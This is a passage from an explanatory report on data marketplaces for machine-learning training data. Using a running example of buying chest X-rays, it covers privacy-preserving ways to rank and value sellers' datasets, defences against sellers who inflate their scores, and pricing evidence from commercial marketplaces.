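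The results reverse in the second test, where volume does best and overlap is nearly useless for the two-class task. All 500 sellers had the same kind of image, so there was little irrelevant data for overlap to filter out, and having a good mixture mattered more. Together, the two tests suggest that buyers should use overlap to discard unsuitable sellers and volume to choose among the rest.

Volume performed worst on tasks with two classes, and the company's task, pneumonia or no pneumonia, is one of them. A correlation of 0.29 means that volume accounts for about 8% of the variation in test results (0.29² ≈ 0.08). If volume and test results both follow a bell curve, the seller with the higher volume in a random pair has the better data about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.54 raises this to 68%.

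Even a weak signal can be useful when there are many sellers. Under the same assumption, the 20 sellers with the highest volume out of 500 would score about 0.6 standard deviations above average on the two-class task. With perfect foresight, the buyer could pick 20 that averaged about 2.2 standard deviations above. With only 30 clinics to choose from, the company would gain much less, and might do better to spend its time checking images.

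The comparison with methods that see all the data rather than a summary was unfair. Lu and colleagues ran two of them, KNN Shapley and LAVA, which estimate the value of individual examples, and both had correlations close to zero. But the researchers had both methods score 1,000 of a seller's images against the seller's other 4,000, so neither used the buyer's reference sample. A seller with only images of healthy lungs could score very well this way. A fair test would have scored each seller's images against the buyer's 100.

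None of the federated measures uses labels, so a clinic with the wrong diagnosis on a third of its X-rays would have the same overlap and volume as if every diagnosis were correct. The embedding model can also miss signs of pneumonia, since the ten main directions capture whatever varies most in the company's images, which may be the patient's position or the exposure. Lu and colleagues suggest that a medical market could use an embedding model built for medical images. The reference sample is also biased, since all 100 images came from one clinic.

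Small sellers are at a disadvantage. Most of the measures stabilized once a seller had about 1,000 images, but volume kept rising with the size of the dataset. The rural clinic with 100 X-rays would get an unreliable overlap score and a low volume, even if its patients were the kind the company lacked. The company's 100 reference images are about enough, because the measures changed little with larger queries.

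### Sellers that inflate their scores

Because clinics do the calculations themselves, a dishonest one could improve its score by padding its data with copied X-rays, which are easy to make. Lu and colleagues replaced more and more of a seller's 10,000 images with duplicates and found that most measures barely changed until the duplication was extreme, such as 50 different images with 200 copies of each. Volume fell as duplicates increased, because the software divides the space into small cells and adjusts for images that land in the same one. A buyer worried about copies should therefore look at volume.

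The researchers damaged photographs in 19 ways, such as blurring and compression, at five levels of severity. Every measure except difference fell as the damage got worse. Heavy random noise and a frosted-glass blur had large effects, while changes in brightness and color saturation had small ones. Difference rose, so a buyer using it would have preferred the damaged photographs.

A seller could also skip the calculation and make up a good answer. Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues argue that this can't work for their measures, because the seller sees the buyer's directions but not the magnitudes, so it doesn't know what to report. This protects the overlap measure to some extent, but not the volume measure, because the seller knows that a bigger number is always better.

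As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose sending false queries along with the real one. The company could build them from unrelated images or random numbers, and the clinic would not know which query was real. Suppose an honest clinic has a spread of 12 along the real directions and 4 along the false ones. A dishonest clinic with the same data triples everything and reports 36 and 12. The company divides the spread along the real directions by the spread along the false ones, gets 3 in both cases, and sees that the second clinic is no better than the first.

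For this to work, honest sellers must score higher on real queries than on false ones. In the experiments, overlap was 2.88 times as high on the real query as on the median false one, and volume was 1.39 times as high. The ratio for plain distance between averages was only 1.02, so false queries would not help a buyer who relied on that measure. None of the sellers tried to cheat, so the results show that the method could expose cheating but not how often it would.

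A determined seller can get around this. A clinic can compare each query with its own X-rays and guess that the closest match is the real one, unless the company builds its false queries from something similar, such as X-rays of knees. And because the exchange doesn't prove that a seller owns the images it measured, a seller with no X-rays could download a public collection, run the calculation honestly on that, and pass every test.

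More recent designs add an outside check on sellers' descriptions of their data. *LLM eBay* (2026) proposes a marketplace for language models that sellers have trained on private data. Each seller submits a model and a numerical description of its training data. The platform then queries the model, derives its own description from the answers, and adjusts the seller's payment according to how closely the two descriptions match. The platform can do this without receiving the data, but the method requires a trained model, which a clinic selling images would not have to submit.

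*PriME-Deal* (2026) is a blockchain design that matches buyers and sellers by certified attributes, without measuring the data. The software keeps these attributes private. A hospital might hold a certificate that it is a teaching hospital and that two radiologists read every scan. If the certifier is careful, certificates are harder to fake than a self-reported score, but they describe the hospital, so the company would not learn from them whether the X-rays resemble its sample.

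### What the answers give away

Lu and colleagues describe their method as private but acknowledge that it has no formal privacy guarantee. They expect that a buyer could not reconstruct images from the replies. This is probably true for a hospital with 10,000 X-rays, but not for every seller. If a clinic had a single image and returned its full projected matrix, each row would be a multiple of that image's embedding, and the buyer could read it off. A buyer could also send the same query before and after a clinic added one patient, and work out that patient's contribution by subtraction. Overlap is safer because it needs only ten magnitudes from the clinic rather than the whole matrix.

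Differential privacy is the usual way to guarantee privacy. It adds enough random noise that an answer hardly depends on any one person's record. *The Fast and the Private* (Huang, Liu et al., 2023) uses it in a dataset search platform called Mileena. The buyer supplies a dataset and a prediction task, and the platform uses summaries prepared in advance to find other datasets that would improve the prediction. The guarantee covers any number of requests, and Huang, Liu and colleagues report no major loss of quality. *Saibot* (2023) describes a similar platform. Both systems work on tables of data, and Mileena relies on simple models such as linear regression, so neither could search X-rays without substantial adaptation.

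A rival that received the query could also work out that the company was interested in chest X-rays, and perhaps what kind. Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues suggest hiding the real directions among extra ones, so false queries could protect the company's plans as well as detect cheating. In their original design, though, both sides sent their magnitudes to a broker for comparison, whereas Lu and colleagues let the buyer compare them.

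### Tests with hospital records

Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, tested seller selection on records from 12 American hospitals. Each hospital in turn acted as the buyer, with the goal of predicting which intensive care patients would die. The researchers trained a simple model to guess which of two hospitals a record came from. Low accuracy meant that the two hospitals' data were similar. They ran the calculation with secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data.

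The similarity score correlated only weakly with the improvement in predictions (−0.18, negative because a higher score means less similar data), less than volume did (0.29). Yet when each hospital added data from its three closest matches by this score, predictions improved for all 12 hospitals. When each added data from only the closest match, predictions improved for 10.

Much of that success probably came from having more data of any kind. Each hospital started with 1,500 records, and adding 1,500 from each of three others quadrupled its data. The alternatives also did fairly well. Fuentes and colleagues measured improvement by AUC, the chance that the model rates a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The median gain was 0.020 with the encrypted comparison and 0.017 when each hospital revealed 30 records. With only 12 hospitals and 400 test patients for each, that gap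 is little evidence that the encrypted comparison works better. Choosing hospitals by their patients' age, gender or race gave median gains of 0.008 to 0.014.

Revealing 30 records is much simpler than encrypted computation, but it exposes the data of 30 real patients. The encrypted method exposes no records, but every hospital needs technical staff to run it, and the researchers assume that no hospital enters false data. For the X-ray company, a small sample shared under a confidentiality agreement may be nearly as informative as the encrypted method, if the clinics' lawyers allow it.

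### Choosing a group of sellers

Ranking clinics one at a time can produce a poor collection. Suppose the company wants half its images to show pneumonia, and one clinic has only pneumonia cases while another has only healthy lungs. Neither archive looks much like the reference sample, so both rank below a clinic whose mix roughly matches it, even though the two together would give the company the mix it wants.

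Li, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace*, measure sellers' data in combination instead. They pool the data in some proportion, then calculate the Wasserstein distance from the pool to the buyer's sample. This distance is the least work needed to reshape one collection of points into another, as if moving piles of earth. In their experiments, it predicted a model's accuracy much better than adding up each seller's separate distance. When three sellers each had different classes of image, the method started with 86% of the data from one seller and moved to nearly equal shares. It also reduced purchases from sellers with mislabeled data, and Lu and colleagues' measures would have missed the mislabeling.

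The experiments had only three simulated sellers, and the number of possible combinations of sellers grows quickly as more join. The method also needs a trusted central platform, a small pilot dataset from each seller and several trial rounds of training. Li and colleagues designed it for a market where the buyer gets a trained model but not the data. A platform that runs the trials and recommends sellers does much of a broker's job, even though it doesn't hold the images.

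### Does it work for text?

Lu and colleagues tested only images but expected the approach to extend to text. Later research on choosing training text has had mixed results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that embeds a few examples of the target task and looks for similar documents in a large general collection. In tests across more than 500 trained models, strong existing methods needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computing power to reach the same performance. Larger models benefited from less strict filtering.

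Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, found much less benefit at a later stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. They sorted a pool of examples into ten groups by similarity to a small sample from the target task, then trained a language model separately on 500 examples from each group. When they measured similarity with ordinary text embeddings, it predicted the results weakly and inconsistently. In one case, the least similar group gave the lowest error on the target sample. As the number of examples grew, random selection often did as well as the popular methods.

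One possible reason for the disagreement is the starting material. A general collection contains a lot of text that is useless for a given task, whereas a set of instructions has already been cleaned and selected. Buyers of text should expect the same pattern as in the image experiments, where relevance was good for rejecting the wrong kind of data but poor for choosing among sellers who all had the right kind.

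Nayak and colleagues got more reliable predictions from gradients, which record how each example would change the model during training. Gradient similarity closely tracked error on the target sample, although it didn't always lead to better test scores. Gradients would be awkward to use in a market because each seller would have to run the buyer's model over its entire dataset, which takes a lot of computation and requires the buyer to hand over the model.

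Another option is to train a small model on each seller's data and see which performs best. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) studies this for 25 text collections, using models that need as little as a hundred-thousandth of the full-size model's computing power. It reports that ordinary test scores for such small models are noisy or no better than chance, and proposes other signals. With any of these measures, someone has to train on the data before the buyer has paid for it.

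### From experiments to working markets

Some researchers are building tools to test dataset search more systematically. *A Survey on Open Dataset Search in the LLM Era* (2025) describes searches in which the user supplies an example dataset or a task instead of keywords. *DSEBench* (2025) provides what its creators say is the first public test collection for searches that combine keywords with example datasets. Both projects concern datasets whose contents or descriptions the search engine can read, so they do not address the hardest part of the X-ray company's problem.

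Search on commercial marketplaces still depends on text. Sun and colleagues built a search engine covering all nine marketplaces in their study, with filters for price, region and how often the seller updates the data. They do not claim that it finds what buyers need. With it, the company would not have to search nine websites separately, but it still could not compare sellers' X-rays with its own sample.

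Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, list matching data to tasks as one of the unsolved problems of data markets. They propose that sellers put small samples into a protected test environment, where the platform would train small models to estimate the full dataset's value, but they do not know how to do this efficiently for millions of datasets. They point out that a profile detailed enough to attract a buyer may reveal so much that the buyer no longer needs the data. Sharing ten magnitudes carries little of that risk, but it leaves the company with a lot to find out before it pays a clinic $10,000.

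## Judging a dataset before paying for it

A clinic that ranks high in a search may still have careless diagnoses, or images that add nothing to what the company already has. The company would like to examine all 500 X-rays before paying $10,000 for them, but the clinic has good reason to refuse. Arrow (1962) described this problem for inventions in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until it has it, and by then it has no need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

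Arrow wrote that the problem would disappear if sellers could keep property rights in how buyers use information. Since they can't do so fully, buyers may base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past. If earlier X-rays were worth about $20 each to the company, it might offer every clinic $20 an image. It would then overpay some clinics and lose others whose images were worth more to it.

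The paradox is worse for data than for inventions. Someone who learns how an invention works still has to build it, which a patent may prevent, but a buyer who opens a folder of X-rays can copy it in minutes and train a model equally well on the copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call this the verification paradox. They add that inspection cannot settle whether a seller has the legal right to sell. An X-ray does not show what the patient agreed to, so even with a perfect test of quality, the buyer has to rely on the contract for that.

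### What a buyer can ask for

The simplest check is a free sample, but a seller could fill it with its best images, so the company should pick the sample at random from a numbered list. A radiologist then has to reread the images to find any wrong diagnoses. If one diagnosis in ten is wrong, a random sample of 50 will include at least one error more than 99% of the time. If only one in fifty is wrong, the sample will contain no errors about a third of the time. A clinic with only 100 images would also have to give away half of them to provide a sample of 50.

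A seller can instead test its own data and report the result. The company would send the clinic its model and test images, and the clinic would train the model and send back an accuracy figure. The company could not verify that figure, and the clinic would have a copy of the company's model.

A trusted third party can run the test for the buyer and the seller. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Markets*, describe a design by Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris called "Try Before You Buy", in which a marketplace tells the buyer how accurate its model would be after training on each dataset. One version tests each dataset alone, and another tests it together with the data the buyer has already bought. The second version can favor a clinic whose data does poorly alone but covers the kind of patients the company still lacks.

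The third party sees everything, so it could copy the images or favor a seller that pays it. Protected hardware could limit what it sees. A joint computation on hidden data, like the one in the hospital experiments, can replace the third party.

| Check | What it reveals before the sale | Who can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Free sample | Some images, to the buyer | The seller, by choosing its best images; the buyer, by keeping the sample and not paying for more |
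| Seller's own report | The buyer's model and test images, to the seller | The seller, by making up the result |
| Trial by a third party | The data, model and test images, to the third party | The third party, by copying data or favoring a seller |
| Joint computation on hidden data | The score, to one or both sides | Either side, by entering false data, unless the method can detect it |

### Small trial runs

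Training the buyer's model on every candidate dataset can cost too much, especially for language models, so developers often try the data on a much smaller model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* found ordinary test scores unreliable for very small models, but how developers run the trial also matters.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared "data recipes", or ways of selecting and mixing text, in more than 20,000 training runs. The small models had roughly 70 to 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. With standard learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, the small models' ranking of recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with the large models'. With much lower learning rates, the correlation exceeded 0.92. If the results follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 means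 that the small model puts about 78% of recipe pairs in the same order as the large model, and 0.92 means about 88%. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) studies the use of a small model to choose individual training examples for a larger one.

The X-ray company can train its real classifier on 500 images, so it doesn't need a smaller model, but it has only 100 images to test on. If the classifier is right about 85% of the time, its measured accuracy will have a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. A clinic's images could easily appear to lower accuracy when they would actually raise it by 2 points. Testing the old and new classifiers on the same images reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

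### DAVED: buying for particular cases

*DAVED* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), short for data acquisition via experimental design, does not need labeled test images. It starts from the cases the buyer wants to predict. In one example, a patient buys other people's X-rays to help diagnose their own. DAVED chooses individual images instead of whole sellers, looking for those that would most reduce the expected error on the buyer's cases.

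The usual alternative is to choose the data that gives the best score on a labeled validation set, a small collection kept for testing. The choice can then fit the quirks of that set. With a single validation image, for example, a buyer would end up with similar images. Lu and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the extra error from choosing this way can be of the order of σ²*d*/*n* in the worst case, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, *d* is how many numbers describe each example, and *n* is the size of the validation set. This is as bad as discarding the purchased data and training on the validation set alone. With 512-number embeddings and 100 validation images, σ²*d*/*n* is about five times the noise variance.

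DAVED assumes that the label is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, plus noise, and that the same weights apply to the sellers' images and the buyer's. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₘ be the embeddings of the buyer's cases and *z*ⱼ the embedding of a seller's image, with price *c*ⱼ. The buyer has a budget *B*, and *w*ⱼ is 1 if it buys image *j* and 0 if not. DAVED chooses the *w*ⱼ to minimize

(1/*m*) × Σᵢ *x*ᵢᵀ *M*⁻¹ *x*ᵢ, where *M* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *z*ⱼ*z*ⱼᵀ and Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ ≤ *B*

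*M* is the information matrix, which measures how much information the purchased images provide about each direction in the embedding space. The quantity *x*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*x* is the variance of the model's prediction at *x*, in units of the noise variance. The formula doesn't use labels, so the platform can choose the images before anyone discloses a diagnosis.

A case with two-number embeddings shows how it works. The buyer must predict at *x* = (1, 0) and starts with the identity matrix as its information matrix, as if it already had one example in each direction. The variance is then 1. Buying an image *z* reduces it by

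(*x*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*z*)² / (1 + *z*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*z*)

| Image bought | Reduction | Variance afterward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0/(1 + 1) = 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 | 2/3 |

The image at (0, 1) may be good, but it gives the buyer no information about the direction in which the buyer has to predict. A second image at (1, 0) would reduce the variance from 1/2 to 1/3, a smaller reduction than the first gave. Price also matters. If the image at (1, 0) costs $40 and the one at (1, 1) costs $20, the image at (1, 1) reduces the variance more per dollar.

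With thousands of images, there are too many possible sets to find the best one exactly. DAVED therefore lets the weights be fractions and improves them one image at a time, using the standard Frank–Wolfe algorithm.

1. The platform gives every image the same small weight and computes *P*, the inverse of the information matrix.
2. Each seller scores its own images. The score is the average of (*x*ᵢᵀ*Pz*ⱼ)² over the buyer's cases, divided by the image's price.
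3. The seller with the highest score works out how much weight to move to that image, and sends the platform this amount and the image's embedding.
4. The platform shrinks all the other weights to make room, and updates *P* with a formula that avoids inverting the matrix again.
5. After many rounds, the platform draws images at random, with the final weights as probabilities, until it has spent the budget.

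Lu and colleagues prove that a closely related version with fixed step sizes gets close to the best possible choice as the number of purchased images grows. They also offer a faster version that scores every image once and buys the highest-scoring ones.

Each round sends only about as many numbers as one embedding contains, so sellers can keep their images on their own computers. But Lu and colleagues recommend two to five times as many rounds as images purchased. For 10,000 X-rays, that would be 20,000 to 50,000 rounds, each of which may reveal the embedding of an image nobody has paid for. The sellers also see the embeddings of the buyer's cases, and the method has no formal privacy guarantee. The main experiments began from a matrix computed on all the sellers' data, so sellers in a real market would have to pool summaries first or accept a cruder starting point.

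### How well DAVED chose

Lu and colleagues compared DAVED with random purchases and seven data valuation methods on artificial data and four medical datasets. The tasks were to predict the length of a hospital stay from patient records, a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, skin tone from a photograph, and a drug's rating from a written review. They averaged the results over 100 simulated buyers. Methods that needed a validation set got 100 labeled examples. The table gives the mean squared error for some of the methods; lower is better.

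| Method | Artificial data, 1,000 examples | Hospital stay, 35,000 | Bone age, 12,000 | Skin tone, 15,000 | Drug rating, 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random purchase | 1.38 | 283.7 | 1,309.1 | 1.49 | 21.4 |
| Data Shapley | 0.87 | too slow | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| KNN Shapley | 1.55 | 229.6 | 1,387.0 | 1.82 | 19.0 |
| LAVA | 1.47 | 417.3 | 1,867.5 | 1.45 | 17.4 |
| Data OOB | 1.24 | 215.6 | 1,020.3 | 1.35 | 10.0 |
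| DAVED, one step | 0.58 | 659.9 | 900.2 | 0.73 | 9.0 |
| DAVED, many steps | 0.37 | 171.4 | 785.2 | 0.67 | 9.2 |

In each of the five columns, one of the two versions of DAVED had the lowest error. But on a smaller set of 1,000 hospital records, four other methods beat DAVED. Some valuation methods did worse than buying at random, as expected from the argument about validation sets.

The improvement on bone age is useful but modest. The square root of the error is about 28 months for DAVED, 32 for Data OOB (the best of the other methods), and 36 for random purchases. These buyers had at most 100 images, so the errors would presumably shrink with a larger purchase. The experiments don't show how much of DAVED's advantage would remain at 10,000 images.

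DAVED also had an advantage in the comparison because it used the cases the buyer wanted to predict, while the methods with validation sets used other examples. The main results don't include a simple rule that used the same information, such as buying the images most similar to the buyer's case, so some of DAVED's better performance may come from having that information.

Lu and colleagues ran another test in which prices varied and cheaper examples had noisier labels. The many-step version again had the lowest error on bone age, at 942 to 1,076 depending on how prices were set, compared with 1,205 to 1,695 for Data OOB. In one setting with artificial data, the one-step version did much worse than random purchases, with an error of 251.5 compared with 77.7.

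DAVED suits the patient in the paper's example better than the X-ray company. Errors tended to rise as the buyer entered more cases at once, so Lu and colleagues recommend one to eight per query. The company has 100 reference images and wants a model that works for thousands of future patients. It would need at least 13 queries just to cover its reference images, and would then have to combine the purchases.

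Like the measures for ranking sellers, DAVED cannot detect wrong diagnoses. A dishonest clinic can also exploit the scoring, since it receives the buyer's cases and could make up embeddings that match them. The company would discover this only after delivery.

### Private scores with a cheating seller

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, designed a protocol for scoring a dataset when the seller might cheat. They assume that each side wants to see the other's data, and that the seller may tamper with the scoring or enter better data than it plans to deliver. They trust the buyer to enter genuine test data. A buyer could enter nonsense to get a low score and argue for a low price, but the paper leaves that problem to later work.

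Before any negotiation, the seller publishes a hash of its dataset, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. When a buyer appears, both sides split their data into random-looking shares. The number 7, for example, could become 12 on one computer and −5 on another, and neither share alone reveals it. The computers work on the shares and combine them only at the end, to reveal the score. Each share carries a check value that depends on a secret key, so the computers will almost certainly detect it if a seller alters a share. They also recalculate the hash from the shares and stop if it differs from the published one.

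The hash shows that the seller tested the same data it committed to earlier, but not that the data are good or that the seller owns them. However, bad diagnoses should lower the score because the buyer's test data have labels, which is an advantage over DAVED.

Checking the whole hash is slow. For 128 kilobytes of data, much less than a full-resolution X-ray, the check took 62 seconds with a specially chosen cipher and 529 seconds with the common SHA-256 hash. Peng and colleagues therefore offer a version that checks a random selection of blocks. Checking 458 blocks gives a 99% chance of catching a seller who falsified 1% of all the blocks, and takes less than a minute for a dataset of any size. Scoring a simple model on 65,536 records of ten numbers each took about 208 minutes with the full check and about 4 seconds with a looser version of the random check.

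The largest model tested was a three-layer neural network for recognizing handwritten digits, with about 118,000 parameters. Scoring it took roughly 97 seconds and showed an accuracy of up to 97.6%. That time excludes training, which could take place on the seller's own computer. The seller could then train the model on data other than the dataset for sale, and a test of the finished model would not reveal this. To prevent it, the protected calculation would have to include training, which would take much more computation.

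### SecDVA and larger models

*SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of full training instead of running it. It also requires less trust, since it doesn't rely on either side following the rules of the calculation, and it hides the buyer's model as well as the buyer's test data. The trading platform supplies random numbers that speed up the cryptography. It doesn't see the data, but it must follow the protocol and not collude with either side.

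As in the earlier protocol, the seller first commits to its dataset, and the computers then work on shares. They estimate how the model's parameters would change if it were trained on the seller's data and, separately, on the buyer's test data. The score depends on how far the seller's change goes in the direction of the buyer's. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the buyer's data would move them by (3, 0) and the seller's by (2, 2). The seller's data then achieve two-thirds of the change the buyer wants, and the change in the second parameter does not affect the score.

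The estimate treats the model as approximately linear, which is reasonable when training only slightly adjusts an existing model. To save computation, SecDVA compares images within batches of 32 and uses a small sample of the dataset to correct for what it misses between batches.

Wang and colleagues tested the score, computed without encryption, on five collections of 10,000 small photographs. Its rank correlation with their reference measure was 0.9, meaning the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighboring pair. But the reference measure is itself based on an estimate of how similar two tasks are, so the test doesn't directly show that a high-scoring dataset produces a better model.

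With encryption, the calculation took about 2 hours and 23 minutes and required sending 6,674 gigabytes of data. The model was ViT-Tiny, an image model with about 6 million parameters, and the images came from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny photographs. SecDVA used only the model's last attention layer. Wang and colleagues also tested a much larger model, ViT-Large, but only without encryption.

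Wang and colleagues ran the encrypted test on a simulated local network with a capacity of 10 gigabits per second. A clinic with a 1-gigabit connection would need nearly 15 hours just to send that much data. The test figures may also cover very few images, because they describe the time as that needed to assess "a data batch". If a batch is 32 images, the company would need 16 batches to assess one clinic's 500 X-rays, which would take about 38 hours at the test's speed and send more than 100 terabytes.

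For a 32-megabyte dataset, SecDVA took 2 milliseconds to check that the seller had entered the data it committed to, compared with 119 seconds for the SHA-256 version from Peng and colleagues, which leaves scoring as the slow step.

A third design, *PrivaDE* (Wong and Ciampi, 2025), saves time by estimating a dataset's value from a small, representative part of it. The protocol also guards against cheating. Wong and Ciampi report online run times of up to 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters. Online times usually leave out preparation that the parties can do in advance, so the figure is not directly comparable with SecDVA's total.

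All of these protocols must reveal a score, which can leak information about the data. A dishonest buyer could use one patient's X-ray as its entire test set, and an unusually high score might suggest that the clinic's data include that patient. *Should We Combine Our Data?* (2026) points out that secure computation does not prevent this kind of leak. Adding noise to the score can help, but existing methods differ in whose data they protect, and protecting both the buyer's and the seller's data is still difficult.

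### Whether private valuation can reach full scale

None of the encrypted tests comes close to the scale of training a large language model. A model with 500 billion parameters would be about 80,000 times the size of ViT-Tiny, and developers train such models on trillions of words. A buyer could more realistically assess a small sample of the text with a small model, but would then depend on the sample being representative and on small models ranking data in the same order as large ones.

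Image classifiers like the X-ray company's are much closer to what the encrypted methods can handle, but the company may still do better to buy a sample. At $20 an image, 50 random X-rays from each of 20 clinics would cost $20,000, and they would count toward the 10,000 it needs. The company could have a radiologist check the diagnoses, train its real model on the images, and then decide which clinics to buy the rest from. The clinics would be paid for everything they disclosed, so the paradox would apply only to the first 50 images from each clinic.

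The company would still have to sign a contract with each clinic before seeing anything. If each contract costs $5,000 and the company rejects five clinics, it will have spent $25,000 on contracts that lead to no purchase. A private score could save that money, but only if the clinics agreed to run the software without first signing a contract.

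## Agreeing on a price

If the company is satisfied that a clinic's 500 X-rays would improve its classifier, the two still need to agree on a price. An appraiser might start from the cost of reproducing the product, but copying the images costs almost nothing. The appraiser could instead estimate the income the images will bring in, but Sun and colleagues point out that income from data varies by use and is hard to predict. The remaining method is to look at what similar products sell for, which works only if sellers publish their prices.

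Data can sell at a wide range of prices because copying it costs so little. The clinic will prepare the images only if it expects to earn at least the $8,000 that preparation will cost. Once they are prepared, it gains from selling a copy at almost any price. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp note in *Data sales and data dilution* that this makes a standard test of market power, the markup over the cost of one more unit, unusable. When that cost is zero, the markup is infinite whether or not the seller has competitors.

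The same images are also worth different amounts to different buyers. A startup with 100 X-rays would gain much more from another 500 than a company that already has 50,000 from similar patients. If a buyer's competitor licenses the same images, the competitor's software may improve just as much, and the buyer can then no longer charge hospitals extra for being more accurate.

### Five pricing methods

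| Method | Where the price comes from | What the buyer risks | What the seller risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Bargaining over each deal | Staff time, and paying more than others did | Staff time, and accepting less than the buyer would have paid |
| Posted price | The seller names one price for the dataset | Paying in full for data that turn out not to help | Asking too little of some buyers and too much of others |
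| Payment per record | A rate times the number of records | Paying for records that add nothing | An order too small to cover preparation |
| Auction | Competing bids | Overestimating the data and bidding too much | Too few bidders |
| Payment by model improvement | A rate times the measured gain | Paying for a lucky test result | Earning nothing after preparing the data |

Auctions usually rely on scarcity. Bidders for a painting compete because only one of them can have it, but a clinic can sell copies of the same X-rays to every buyer, so buyers don't have to outbid each other unless the clinic limits the number of copies. A company buying X-rays could instead run a procurement auction, in which 40 clinics state their prices and the company buys from the 20 lowest bidders, but clinics with careless diagnoses might bid lowest.

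*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) studies a procurement auction that deals with this problem. Sellers can first give away a few samples, and the buyer judges quality by how much the samples vary. In the auction, sellers then do best on average by reporting their costs honestly. The buyer in this model wants to estimate a single unknown number, so less variation means better data. For X-rays, little variation could mean that the images are nearly identical, so the company would need a different test of quality.

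With payment by improvement, the company trains its classifier with and without the clinic's images and pays for each percentage point of added accuracy. The clinic has to trust the company's test or insist on a neutral one. The payment also depends on the order of purchases, since the first clinic's images might add three points while equally good images from the twentieth clinic might add almost none.

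### What marketplaces list

One version of *What Is the Price of Data?* covers 213,964 products from 38 marketplaces and individual sellers. Of these, 198,743 came from Advaneo, a catalog of free public data with a single paid product. About 28% of the other products had a price. Including Advaneo lowers the share to a misleading 2%, or about 4,200 products.

*Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces* (Andrés Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris), the full paper from the same project, analyzes 4,162 priced products. Prices started at a few dollars. The median subscription cost $1,417 a month and the most expensive $150,000. For one-off purchases, the median was $2,176 and the maximum $500,000. Many of the cheapest products were tidied versions of public records, such as company filings with the US securities regulator.

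The researchers then trained models to predict prices from the listings. The best model accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of price. About two-thirds of its predictive power came from what data a product contained and how much. For healthcare data, the contents mattered more than the quantity, probably because the category ranged from doctors' contact details to clinical trials. How often the seller updated the data also helped to predict healthcare prices. These results do not give the company a going rate for chest X-rays.

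*DaDaDa* is more recent and includes five Chinese exchanges. Of its 16,147 products, 6,706 were free, 4,929 had a price and 4,510, or almost half of those that weren't free, were open to negotiation. Pricing varied widely between platforms, from the Zhejiang exchange, where nearly every product had a price, to the Shanghai exchange, where none did.

The best model that Sun and colleagues trained on these listings explained 83% of the variation in log prices, but its individual estimates were rough. The average error was 0.8 on the log scale, or a factor of about 2.2 if the logarithms are natural, so the model could easily value a $10,000 dataset at $4,500 or $22,000. The 83% is high partly because prices range from cents for a single query to $100,000 for a year's subscription, and the type of sale is one of the model's inputs. When the researchers trained models on eight marketplaces and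 tested them on the ninth, Snowflake, the best model's share of variation explained fell to 74% and the typical error grew to a factor of 4.5 or more.

Comparing prices across marketplaces is difficult even for a person. AWS sorts products into 12 categories, while Datarade has 25 broad ones and more than 560 narrow ones, so Sun and colleagues had to match them by hand. If a listing omits the number of records, a buyer can't calculate the price per record. The listings also show only asking prices and omit discounts and private contracts.

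Announced deals for AI training data give a better idea of what buyers have agreed to pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected these examples from company filings, announcements and press reports.

| Data | Reported price | Seller and buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books | $5,000 per title, half of it for the author | HarperCollins to Microsoft |
| Unpublished video | $1 to $4 per minute | Independent creators to OpenAI and Meta |
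| Stock images | 2 to 4 cents each | Freepik to unnamed AI companies |
| Independent music | €0.30 to €2 per track | Audius and small labels to European AI music companies |
| News archive | More than $250 million over five years | News Corp to OpenAI |
| Anonymized patient and genetic data | $200 million over three years | Tempus, buyer not named |

At $20 each, the X-rays in the running example cost 500 to 1,000 times as much as a stock image. They may be worth that much, since each comes with a diagnosis and few sellers have them. The Tempus deal is the closest comparison, but the reported terms do not include the number of patients, so an outsider cannot calculate a price per record.

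### Buyers who wait or bid low

A marketplace could let software set prices from past bids, but buyers would then have a reason to bid low. Suppose the price of a clinic's images is the average of the last ten bids, all of them $10,000. A company that would pay up to $12,000 for the images instead bids $2,000 four times. The average falls to $6,800, and the company buys at that price. With most goods, the company would risk losing the last one to another buyer, but data don't run out.

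In *Protecting Data Markets from Strategic Buyers* (2022), Raul Castro Fernandez presents a pricing algorithm designed to resist such tactics. Zhang and colleagues describe its three safeguards. Epoch-Shield limits the effect of any single bid on the price. Time-Shield makes a low bidder wait before trying again. The wait lasts until the algorithm predicts that such a bid might be competitive, so a buyer who really can't pay more loses nothing. Uncertainty-Shield adds random noise to the price, which makes it harder to guess from earlier bids. Too much noise would reduce the seller's revenue, because past bids are also the best guide to what buyers will pay.

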